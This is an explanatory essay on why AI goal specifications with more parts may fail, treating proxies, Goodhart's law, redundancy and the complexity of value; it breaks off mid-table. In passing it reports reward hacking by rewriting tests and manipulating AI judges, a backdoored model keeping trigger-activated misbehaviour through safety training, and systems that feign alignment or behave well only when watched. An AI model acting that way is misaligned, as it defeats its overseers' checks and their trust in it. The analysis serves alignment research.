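# Complexity in AI goal specifications: when more parts mean more ways to fail

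## What is a goal specification, and what makes one complex?

A goal specification is whatever people write, code or train into an AI system to determine what it should pursue or how it should behave. It can be a formula that scores outcomes, a document of rules, or a procedure for working out what people want. Researchers disagree about how much detail a good specification contains. Some argue that each added rule or term could be wrong or interfere with the others. Others answer that a short specification leaves out things people care about, and that a capable system will sacrifice whatever is missing. Judging between these views requires clear definitions, because people use "complex" in several senses and "fail" in even more.

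### Three examples

The simplest kind of specification is a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does. Training adjusts the system to raise that score. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a reward function in a small simulated world called Monster Gridworld. The agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 each time it collides with a monster. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. This reward has two terms, but if a part is any piece of a specification that can be wrong on its own, it has more than two parts. Each term has a weight and depends on a definition in the code of what counts as collecting or colliding.

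The reward behind many chatbots looks just as short. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $x$ a prompt and $y$ the model's answer. The score $r_\phi$ comes from a second network trained to predict which of two answers human raters would prefer. The last term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version of itself, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The formula fits on one line, but $r_\phi$ stands for a whole neural network that nobody wrote by hand.

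A constitution, or model spec, is a written document that sets out how a language model should behave. Developers use it to train and evaluate their models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publish one. Such documents mix prohibitions, default behaviours, definitions and rules about which instructions take priority. An earlier, much shorter example is the goal that Shah and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's InstructGPT, which is to be helpful, truthful and harmless. That goal doesn't specify what the model should do when a truthful answer would be harmful.

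The reward and the constitution are both direct specifications because they state what the designers want. An indirect specification gives only a procedure for finding that out. The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which a machine would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and then act accordingly.

### Three things that go by the name of complexity

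Description length, which computer scientists also call algorithmic or Kolmogorov complexity, is the size of the shortest complete statement of something. It can be much smaller than the page count. For example, a list of a thousand names can be shortened to "all staff" if it covers a firm's whole payroll. A specification also has a number of parts and a number of interactions, which are effects that appear only when two or more parts apply to the same situation.

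Description length, number of parts, and interactions between parts can vary separately, even in a small case. Suppose an office must decide who may open a certain file. It could keep a list of a thousand names chosen with no pattern. The list has a large description length and a thousand parts, but the parts don't interact. A wrong name lets in one wrong person and affects no one else, and a clerk can check the list by reading it once. The office could instead adopt a one-sentence rule that the owner may open the file, and anyone who may open it may let in anyone else. This rule has a short description and few parts, but nobody can tell from it who will end up with access, because each permission depends on the ones before it.

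In a 1975 survey of how computers protect information, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder ran into this difficulty when they asked whether a user named O'Hara had any way to reach file X. Checking the list of authorised users is not enough to answer this, because he may have the right to change who has access, or to change who has that right, and so on.

The values a system acts on can also interact in ways that are hard to see. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach. Either train can turn off alone with no harm beyond some delay, but if both turn off, they crash.

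| What the trains do | Value to the humans | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

An inspector who tried the switches one at a time would find no flaw in the agent's values. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that such a mismatch can exist, not how often training produces one. But inspection quickly gets harder as switches are added, because each one doubles the number of settings. Twenty switches have $2^{20}$ settings, a little over a million.

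The complexity of a specification is separate from the complexity of what people value. Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, holds that no short, direct description captures human values, but he restricts the claim to a machine that must be complete as it stands, without observing humans any further. If the machine can observe them further, its specification can be short however complicated the values are. "Do what Maria wants" is four words long, though a full description of what she wants would fill volumes. What the machine does then depends heavily on how it interprets "wants".

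Yudkowsky acknowledges that a very simple computer, with perhaps 100 internal states, might in principle identify human values by re-running evolutionary histories until a species much like ours appeared. Strictly speaking, human values would then be simple, because description length ignores how long a program runs. He therefore counts only methods that people could carry out and would find acceptable, which excludes one that creates and discards a hundred billion intelligent species.

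### How a part fails

A part of a specification can go wrong in at least five ways:

- It omits something. If the gridworld agent tramples seedlings on its way to the apples, and the designers mind, their reward has no term for it.
- It misstates something. Set the penalty for a monster at 0.1 instead of 1, and a single apple pays for ten collisions.
- It conflicts with another part. One rule in a constitution might require a full answer to every medical question while another forbids stating lethal doses, and then a nurse asks for a lethal dose. If the rules have equal authority and no response can satisfy both, the document contains an inconsistency.
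- The statement is right and the implementation is wrong, as when the designers meant every collision to count but their code overlooks diagonal ones.
- The statement and the code are both right, and the system still learns something else.

Shah and colleagues call the last of these goal misgeneralisation: the system keeps its competence in a new situation but puts it to work on a goal that merely happened to fit the training. They trained one Monster Gridworld agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always around and shields are worth having. Then they let it run for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone it went on collecting shields, at the expense of apples, although no shield had ever earned it a point. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which had seen the world without monsters, behaved properly. The two agents had the same reward. What cured the fault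 was a wider range of training situations, and no edit to the specification would have been to the point. (A specification with more parts presumably needs a wider range still, if each part is to make a visible difference somewhere in training.)

An unwanted result doesn't show which of these failures caused it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist that investigators trace it to the specification, the learning, the execution or some combination before blaming the objective. They also observe that a specification can differ from what people want without doing harm. For example, if $G_H$ is the human evaluation of a course of action, $G_S$ is its score under the specification, and $G_S = aG_H + b$ with $a > 0$, the scores may all be wrong, but the ranking is unchanged and the same choice scores highest. The difference matters when the top-scoring choice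 is one that people would find unacceptable.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Designers can rarely measure what they want, so most specifications contain proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for it. For example, human approval is a proxy for the quality of an answer, and a passed test is a proxy for working software. How well a proxy works depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system searches for whatever scores well. This pressure is separate from the proxy itself. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) notes that two systems can use the same evaluator but differ in how aggressively they search against it.

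Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes this wording and describes four ways this can happen, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the regressional case, the proxy is only partly correlated with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the extremal case, hard optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. In the causal case, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but a system that selects for length gets longer answers that are no better.

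In the adversarial case, someone or something manipulates the proxy. In 2022, that paper described its own models as too weak to do this. Four years later, Wang and colleagues list rewriting tests and manipulating AI judges among the known patterns.

How much harm follows depends on the size of the worst errors. Suppose that the specification $G_S$ and the true goal $G_H$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every available course of action. Sienicki and Sienicki prove that choosing the best option by $G_S$ then loses at most $2\varepsilon$ by $G_H$, because the specification can overrate its top choice by $\varepsilon$ and underrate the truly best option by another $\varepsilon$. Designers seldom have such a guarantee. They know that the error was small on the cases they tested, but a strong search goes beyond those cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application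 to value alignment*, show that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how frequent very large errors are. Depending on the tail, further optimisation may be useless for the true goal (the weak law) or damage it (the strong law), and long tails make damage more likely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, remark that most published examples of misspecified objectives are benign and that designers can typically fix them by modifying the objective, though they expect catastrophe when a sufficiently capable system pursues a fixed one.

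### Where the preference for few parts comes from

The preference for simple designs is older than AI alignment. Saltzer and Schroeder put "economy of mechanism" first among eight principles for secure computer systems: "Keep the design as simple and small as possible." They argued that a mistake that opens an unwanted way into a system does not show up in ordinary use, because ordinary users do not try it. Finding the mistake requires inspecting the software line by line, which only works on a small design. By the time they wrote, deliberate break-in exercises on many large systems had all succeeded. A later security textbook chapter, InformIT's *Design Principles for Security Mechanisms*, extends the reasoning to interactions between components, since fewer interactions mean fewer checks on the data passing between them.

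Not every principle on the 1975 list favors simplicity. Separation of privilege recommends a lock with two keys over a lock with one, so that no single accident or betrayal opens it. The second key is an extra part that makes the system safer. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings, so a design that violates one deserves a careful review, which may find that the problem is unimportant.

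Yudkowsky applied this way of thinking to alignment in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. Amber, a philanthropist, wants to protect a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. Coral, a security professional, asks why she wouldn't hide seven keys instead of one. The seven keys are not independent. An attacker who can read the disk directly probably gets them all, and the code that hides the fourth key may contain the bug that lets him in. Coral proposes storing only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that can be used to check a password but not to recover it, so that the system can survive somebody reading the file.

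Saltzer and Schroeder wanted people to have less mechanism to inspect. Coral instead counts the assumptions in the argument that the system is safe. Hashing removes one of those assumptions, whether or not it shortens the code.

Extending the argument from passwords to AI depends on Coral's claim that the danger comes more from optimisation than from an enemy. In her example, a program takes one kilobyte of input, and $10^{100}$ of the roughly $10^{2400}$ possible inputs make it misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but a process that selects for bad inputs might. An AI system that searches hard for a high score can be such a process, even without an attacker, if the highest scores come from the faulty part of its specification.

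This is a good reason to worry about rare faults, but a weaker reason to prefer short specifications. Neither work measured whether designs with fewer parts fail less often. A password system also has a clear standard of success, so an engineer can usually tell whether a simplification has lost anything. That is much harder to tell with human values, and the part removed may be something people wanted. Still, Coral accepts extra lines of defence in the dialogue as long as they do not make the whole harder to understand or easier to attack, and she grants that two true assumptions are better than one false one.

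## Why would more parts mean more ways to fail?

The case against long specifications combines some simple arithmetic with several assumptions about how faults behave. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes a blunt version from another work: as a system grows more complex, the errors in its design grow in proportion "or perhaps even exponentially", and a single bug would void any guarantee of safety. That passage is about whole AI systems that improve themselves. Applied to goal specifications, the argument needs five premises:

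1. Every part has some chance of being wrong.
2. Whether one part is wrong has no bearing on whether another is.
3. Two parts that are each right on their own can still clash.
4. A system that searches hard for a high score will find the faults.
5. One fault is enough to make the whole specification fail.

If all these premises are true, a specification with more parts is more likely to fail. Few people would dispute that any part can be wrong, but the other premises hold only for some specifications.

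### The product rule

Suppose a specification has $n$ parts and each is right with probability $p$. If the faults are independent, then

$$P(\text{all parts right}) = p^n$$

Engineers use the same rule for machines whose components are in series, meaning that the machine fails if any component fails. An old string of Christmas lights is wired this way, so one dead bulb puts out all the others.

If each part of a specification is 98% likely to be right, the probability that every part is right is 0.90 for 5 parts, 0.67 for 20, and 0.36 for 50. The probability falls even though the individual parts are just as reliable in the long specification as in the short one. To have a 0.95 chance of getting all 20 parts right, the drafters would need about 99.74% reliability from each, which means making mistakes about an eighth as often. For a given overall reliability, doubling the number of parts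 roughly halves the error rate each part can have.

### When the faults are not independent

The probabilities of the separate parts don't determine the probability that all of them are right, because that also depends on how the faults coincide. They do set limits on it. If part $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, then

$$1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i) \;\le\; P(\text{all parts right}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

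with zero as the floor if the left side is negative. The lower limit applies when no two faults ever occur together, so that each one ruins a specification that would otherwise have been right. The upper limit applies when the faults overlap as much as possible. With equally reliable parts, this means that either everything is right or everything is wrong.

| Parts, each 98% reliable | All right, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Pairs of parts |
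|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 190 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.98 | 1,225 |

In each row, the independent figure is nearer the bottom of the range than the top, so someone who wrongly assumes independence is more likely to be much too pessimistic than much too optimistic. Faults in a written specification probably do cluster, since the same people usually write all of it. If twenty rules rely on one definition of "harm" and the definition is bad, all twenty are wrong. Suppose each rule has a 2% chance of being wrong, and half of that comes from a shared mistake that has a 1% chance of occurring. The chance that all twenty rules are right is then 0.81, compared with 0.67 if the faults were independent.

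Clustering leaves the average number of wrong parts at 0.4 in a set of twenty but concentrates them in fewer specifications, so each faulty one has more of them. That may be an advantage if testers notice a specification with many wrong parts more easily than one with just one, but it is a disadvantage if they don't notice.

Adding a part to a specification can't raise the probability that every part is right, because the longer list is entirely right only when the shorter list is too. This holds whether or not errors in the parts are independent, and it is the most secure piece of the argument. But it covers only what the specification contains, not what it leaves out, so a blank specification would count as having no errors.

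### Clashes between parts

A set of $n$ parts has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is why the last column of the table grows so quickly. Going from 20 parts to 50 multiplies the number of parts by two and a half and the number of pairs by more than six. Adding one rule to a list of 50 creates 50 new pairs to check. Some problems may also appear only when three rules apply together, and the number of groups of three rises from 1,140 with 20 parts to 19,600 with 50.

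Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who says that each statement in a program may seem reasonable to the programmer, yet combining the statements in ways the programmer didn't plan may give an unreasonable result. Valiant calls this brittleness and considers it inevitable when people program a system by hand for a subject that has no good theory, whether the system uses logic or probability. What people want from an AI system seems to be such a subject.

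More pairs give drafters more to check, but many pairs can't clash because their two rules never apply to the same situation. If one pair in a hundred clashes, 20 parts contain about two clashes and 50 parts about twelve. If one in a thousand does, 20 parts probably contain none and 50 parts about one. Yampolskiy's quoted passage gives no measurements that would establish the rate for real systems. Clashes between two rules also can't produce exponential growth on their own, since the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of parts. Exponential growth would require problems from combinations of every size, as in the railway example, where each added switch doubled the number of settings to inspect.

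Drafters can also reduce the number of pairs that matter. If twenty rules are split into four groups of five, and no two groups ever apply to the same situation, there are 40 pairs to check instead of 190. A rule of precedence may help even more. "Safety rules override style rules" adds one part but settles every clash between a safety rule and a style rule in advance, so a longer specification can be more reliable than a shorter one. But if the order is wrong, the mistake affects every clash the rule settles.

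### Why search makes the average misleading

For a system under strong optimisation pressure, the share of a specification's parts that are right can be a poor guide to what will happen, even if that share is 98%.

Suppose one part of the specification greatly overrates a certain kind of bad plan, and one in every thousand plans available to the system is of that kind. A system that picked plans at random would carry out a bad one 0.1% of the time. If it instead considers 1,000 plans and carries out the one that scores highest, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the bad plans is among them, and if the overrating is large enough, a bad plan will score highest. With 10,000 plans, failure is almost certain, even though the specification hasn't changed.

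If a part scores a good plan too low, the system usually finds another that is nearly as good, but if a part scores a bad plan too high, the system tends to choose it. Selecting for a high score therefore favours the harmful errors. A reversed sign in a reward is the extreme case, since it gives the worst behaviour the best score. In a private message that Yampolskiy quotes, Rob Bensinger of MIRI compares the problem to cryptography, because optimisation puts systems into unusual states and often steers them towards loopholes in the safety measures. This is an informed opinion, not a finding, but the calculation above shows how it could be true.

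When a system searches hard for a high score, errors in the parts of that score can stop cancelling out. If a score adds up twenty terms, each slightly off, then in ordinary use some are too high and others too low, and the total may be about right. A system that searches hard can push up the most overrated term and neglect the rest. The outcome then depends mainly on the worst error, and a longer specification has more terms where a large error could occur.

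How quickly the worst error grows with the number of parts depends on how the drafters' errors are distributed. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest overestimate averages about 1.2 standard deviations among 5 parts and about 2.2 among 50, so ten times as many parts less than doubles the worst error. When very large errors are common, the worst one grows much faster. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew the same distinction between short and long tails in their work on Goodhart's law. A long list of parts with small, bounded errors may therefore hold up better against search than a short list with one unbounded error.

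### Parts that back each other up

The premise that one fault is enough to cause failure doesn't hold when parts work in parallel, because then only one of them has to work. The two-key lock that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended is an example. In a specification, one rule might forbid an assistant to release medical records, and another might require it to ask a person before releasing anything private. If the assistant follows either rule, it won't release the records without the person's approval.

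If two checks each miss 10% of bad acts and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. The second check is an extra part, and it cuts failures to a tenth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. Each of the ten is less reliable, but if they fail independently, all ten fail together only once in ten billion times. This is the reasoning behind defence in depth, the practice of using several protections so that safety doesn't rest on any one of them.

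Dung and Mai then suppose that the ten techniques always fail on the same occasions. In that case, the probability of failure is 10%, the same as with only one technique. When a single cause disables several components at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy, and that the nuclear industry has led the work on them since the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

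Even a small overlap makes a large difference. In a simple model that engineers use, a fixed fraction of each component's failures comes from a shared cause and the rest are independent. If a tenth of each check's misses are shared, two checks together miss

$$0.01 + 0.09^2 \approx 0.018$$

or about 1.8% of bad acts, nearly twice the independent figure. For Dung and Mai's ten techniques the effect is far greater. A shared tenth raises the probability of joint failure from one in ten billion to about 1%, which is no better than the single technique they started with.

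If any one check can block an act, each added check also creates another chance of blocking a good one. The table below assumes that each check misses 10% of bad acts and blocks 5% of good ones, and that the wrongful blocks are independent.

| Number of checks | Bad acts missed, if independent | Bad acts missed, if a tenth are shared | Good acts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
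| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 23% |

The same five checks work in parallel against bad acts, since any one of them can stop the act, and in series for good acts, which have to pass all five. If the checks share a tenth of their misses, going from two checks to five stops less than one more bad act out of every hundred but blocks 13 more good ones. An assistant with many overlapping prohibitions could therefore become very unhelpful without becoming much safer.

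The same five checks work better if at least two must vote to block an act before it is blocked. Wrongful blocks then fall from 23% to about 2%, while missed bad acts stay at about 1%. This arrangement needs an extra part to count the votes, and a fault in that part can disable all five checks at once. Still, the example shows that how the parts are connected can matter more than how many there are.

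Shared faults also have opposite effects in the two arrangements. They raise the chance of complete success when every part must be right, as they did with the bad definition of "harm", but when one part backs up another, a shared fault disables both. Drafters who use the same vocabulary in all their rules may therefore make the rules more consistent but worse as safeguards for each other.

When the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, assesses a faulty component, it adjusts that component's failure probability in its risk model. It also adjusts the probability of a common-cause failure among the components meant to back it up. In its experience, this second adjustment often contributes substantially to the estimated risk. Similarly, reviewers who find that one rule in a specification misuses a term should trust the neighbouring rules less, especially any they were counting on to catch that rule's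 mistakes.

### Do alignment methods fail together?

Dung and Mai examined whether different methods of aligning AI systems could fail for the same reasons. They compared seven methods with seven conditions under which a method might fail, including a sudden jump in capability, collusion between AI systems, and a system that pretends during training to share its developers' goals.

Three of the methods fit easily into the way developers already train models. One uses ratings by people, and another uses ratings by an AI system that follows a written constitution. In the third, called weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions. The only difference they find is that collusion threatens the methods in which AI systems supervise. If any of those five conditions arose, a developer who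 used all three methods might have little more protection than one method would provide.

Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai conclude that the two together would cover almost all of the seven conditions, if developers can get them to work in the same system. The main exception is the risk that a system may draw dangerous lessons from its alignment training when it meets new situations. They find that risk in every method but one, a proposal for an AI that explains and answers questions without pursuing goals.

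These are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. Two methods can also be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same occasions, so the comparison doesn't measure how often they fail together. Dung and Mai cite more direct evidence from Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who experimented on a model that misbehaved whenever its prompt contained a certain trigger. Training the model on human ratings, on good examples and against hostile prompts did not reliably remove the behaviour, even in combination.

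These points about training methods also matter for written specifications, because a model usually learns the rules of a constitution through a single training process. Two rules that look independent on the page may fail together if training teaches the model to behave well only when it seems to be under observation.

Dung and Mai also conclude that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one whose weaknesses other methods share. Suppose the existing check misses 10% of bad acts. If a second check misses only 5%, but the first check misses all of those too, 5% still get through. If the second check instead misses 30%, independently of the first, only 3% get through.

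### The multiple-stage fallacy

Another objection, from Yudkowsky, is that anyone can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, giving each a modest probability and multiplying. He calls the method "doomed" and advises against using it.

*Multiple stage fallacy*, an Arbital article, illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination. The article suggests that Silver's mistake was probably to assume that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have only even odds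 at the next, and it does not fault him for starting with a low number.

The argument from parts has the same form as Silver's forecast, and Arbital's list of errors applies to it quite closely.

One error is to choose a middling probability for each part, since the conclusion depends heavily on that figure. The figure of 98% is only an illustration, though it may sound generous. If each of fifty parts has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 95%. At 90% each, it is about 0.5%. A mistake somewhere among the fifty becomes more likely than not once the figure for each part drops below about 98.6%, so a mistake is more likely than not at 98% but not at 99%.

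Another error is to estimate each step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps went well. If the first nineteen rules turned out to be right, the team that wrote them is probably careful, and the twentieth is more likely to be right than it seemed at the start. The correction can be small, however. Suppose half of all drafting teams get 99.5% of their rules right and the other half get 96.5%, for an average of 98%. The chance that twenty rules are all right is then 0.70 instead of 0.67, and for fifty rules it is 0.47 instead of 0.36. The correction can be much larger when each step is given even odds, as in Silver's estimate.

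Arbital also warns against overlooking other routes to the same result. Trump won the nomination without the contested convention that Silver had counted as the last stage. Similarly, in a specification, a second rule may catch what the first one missed, or the designers may fix the fault before it does harm.

Lastly, a motivated sceptic can always list more stages. "Do not help with illegal or dangerous activities" could count as one rule, two, or dozens. Splitting it does not make the assistant any less safe, so the parts must share the original risk. If the whole rule is right with probability 0.98, two independent halves must each be right with probability of about 0.99. Giving each half 0.98 instead adds nearly two percentage points of risk, even though the rule has not changed.

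Jeff Kaufman defends multiplying the probabilities of separate steps in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He wrote it after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman says he wanted cryonics to work and that, before building his model, he chose the probability at which he would sign up. He thinks listing the steps forces people to consider each one and protects them from the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do.

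That is worth taking seriously because people also make the opposite mistake to the one that worries Yudkowsky. If 90% of the marbles in a bag are red and you draw seven times, putting the marble back after each draw, the chance that all seven are red is 48%. Yet psychologists have found that most people prefer this bet to one with an even chance. They seem to start from the 90% and adjust too little. A drafter who has checked twenty rules and feels nearly sure of each could become overconfident about the whole set in the same way. Listing the parts is therefore useful even when nobody should trust the result of multiplying their probabilities.

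### What a fair count requires

A fair count of the ways a specification can fail includes only parts whose failure would matter, allows for parts that back each other up, counts a shared cause once, and considers conflicts only between rules that can apply to the same case. It must also include failures caused by what the specification leaves out. Suppose an airline writes 20 rules for an assistant that handles refunds, and each rule has a 0.98 probability of being right. Multiplying these probabilities gives a probability of about 0.67 that all 20 are right.

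Eight of the rules concern tone and layout, where a mistake is only a nuisance. Of the other twelve, eight stand alone, and the chance that all eight are right is 0.85. The remaining four form two pairs in which each rule backs up the other. Even if a tenth of their faults are shared, each of these pairs fails only about 0.2% of the time, which barely changes the overall probability. If ten pairs of the twelve rules can apply to the same request, and each has a 1% chance of a hidden, unresolved conflict, the probability falls to 0.77. If there is also a 10% chance that the rules omit something serious, it falls to 0.69.

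These figures are invented, and the result is close to 0.67 only by coincidence, but the calculation is useful for showing where the risk lies. The eight rules that stand alone account for the largest share, followed by the clashes and the omissions, while the backed-up pairs account for almost none. Adding a third rule to either pair would therefore achieve little, and the time would be better spent looking for clashes or omissions.

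Suppose the airline shortens the document by deleting four of the rules that stand alone, which also removes half of the possible clashes. With the same figures, the probability that nothing serious is wrong with the remaining rules rises from 0.77 to 0.87. The deletion is still a mistake if it raises the chance of a serious omission from 10% to more than about 21%.

A count of the parts also has to include those that aren't written down. If the airline replaced all 20 rules with "treat customers fairly", the assistant would still need to decide what is fair when a flight is late, when a passenger is ill or when two people claim the same refund, and it could get any of those decisions wrong. The instruction would have fewer written parts, but the rest would depend on how the model interprets "fairly", which the airline can't check by reading the instruction.

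## What goes wrong when a specification is too simple?

"Treat customers fairly" is a usable instruction only for someone who already knows a good deal about fairness. If an AI assistant lacks that knowledge, its designers must supply it. The argument for detailed specifications starts from the amount of knowledge they would have to supply.

### Why human values may resist summary

The complexity-of-value thesis combines three claims, which Yudkowsky calls intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility:

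- Human values consist of many separate facts that don't follow from one another.
- No short rule generates those facts.
- A description that is only slightly incomplete can lose most of the value.

As evidence of intrinsic complexity, Yudkowsky cites a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. He argues that the list cannot safely be shortened by treating some items as means to others. Freedom tends to make people happier, so a machine that pursued happiness might also provide freedom while it had few options. A powerful machine could produce more happiness by keeping a vast number of brains in a state of maximum pleasure, and it would then have no use for freedom.

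The claim that human values can't be compressed into a short formula rests partly on a counting argument. There are so few short computer files that fewer than one in $10^{24}$ of all possible 1,000-byte files can be compressed to 990 bytes. If human values were like a file picked at random, a one-line formula for them would be very unlikely to exist. But they came from evolution and culture, which may have left patterns in them. Ordinary English text has patterns and compresses easily, even though most possible files don't. Yudkowsky grants that nobody has a single demonstration that defeats every proposed formula.

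The 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* claims that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals would contain "almost nothing of worth". It gives the example of an imaginary machine that has 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a worthwhile life. If the missing bytes required somebody to be conscious of that life, the machine might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it.

Yudkowsky thinks that finding out facts has a simple core, roughly a preference for simple theories that fit the evidence, so a system that learns to answer some factual questions well may also be able to answer very different ones. If values have no such core, a system's good behaviour in tests on three kinds of moral problem is weak evidence that it will behave well on a fourth.

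### The burning building

Yudkowsky illustrates this problem with a story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Your mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't go in to rescue her, but you have an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, so you identify your mother with a photograph and set the device to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air, away from the centre, which meets the specification but doesn't save her.

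The device also has an Emergency Regret Button. As a safeguard, every wish automatically carries a heavy penalty for futures in which the user presses the button. But when a burning beam kills the user before they can reach it, the penalty doesn't apply, just as it wouldn't if the user were happy with the outcome.

Suppose you try again and forbid futures that scatter the building over a wide area. Your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

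Yudkowsky compares such repairs to the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to word wishes so carefully that a genie could not twist them. Its "Wish For Immortality 1.1" asks for a body that heals at a rate three standard deviations above average. It also asks for protection from any illness or injury that causes pain or disability for more than ten days in a row or fifteen in a year, which, taken literally, still allows ten straight days of severe pain.

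He then invents a rescue wish in the project's style, which defines "mother" by birth and shared genes. The wish doesn't require her to be alive, though it rules out exploding the building, crumbling the walls so that the building no longer has an outside, and waiting for the fire to burn out so that a worker can remove the body.

You have to keep adding clauses because each one gives a verdict without the reason behind it. You forbid the explosion because you foresee that it would kill your mother, but the device receives only the ban on explosions. To cover everything this way, you would need a verdict on every possible course of events. You would also miss many of the worst ones, since people seldom think of plans they would find abhorrent. Yudkowsky gives the example of early biologists who expected selection for small populations to produce animals that restrained their breeding. When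 experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the animals evolved cannibalism instead.

He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". This is an argument for putting more into a specification, but against adding prohibitions one at a time. A single clause requiring that the mother be alive and unhurt would have excluded the explosion, the fall and the wait.

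The result also depends on how strongly the device favours greater distance. Suppose firefighters had a 1 in 100 chance of reaching her and the gas main had a 1 in a million chance of exploding. If you had asked only for a future in which she is outside, a rescue by firefighters would have been about 10,000 times as likely as the explosion. But you asked for distance, and if the device favours the longer distance by a factor of more than 10,000, the explosion becomes more likely. Asking only for her to be outside isn't safe either, because people fall from windows during fires. Still, a crude goal does much less damage when the system meets it in an ordinary way.

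### What happens to whatever the goal omits

Designers often leave things out knowingly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares rewards with commercial contracts, which have gaps because covering every circumstance is impossible or too costly, or because a term would be too costly to enforce. Similarly, a designer may know that something matters but have no way yet to build it into a workable reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore advise researchers to assume that they usually can't specify a perfect reward.

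*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the harm that gaps in a specification can cause. In the model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so at some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a machine a fixed proxy that counts only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as possible.

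They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources for something the proxy counts.

Losing all of an omitted attribute need not be a disaster, so they also ask when the harm has no limit. The answer has two conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually make it either impossible or unacceptable, however low the person sets the standard for "acceptable". In mathematical terms, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least $u$ must be compact for every $u$.
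- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

However low a level of utility we choose, optimisation will then eventually take the person below it if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true whatever search method the machine uses.

To see how the harm builds up, suppose a person divides 100 units between two goods, $a$ and $b$, and values the result at $\ln a + \ln b$. The machine's proxy counts only $a$. (The example fits the theorem exactly if the attributes are $\ln a$ and $\ln b$.) The last column gives the value of the same divisions under $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ instead.

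| $a$ | $b$ | $\ln a + \ln b$ | $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 | 10.1 |
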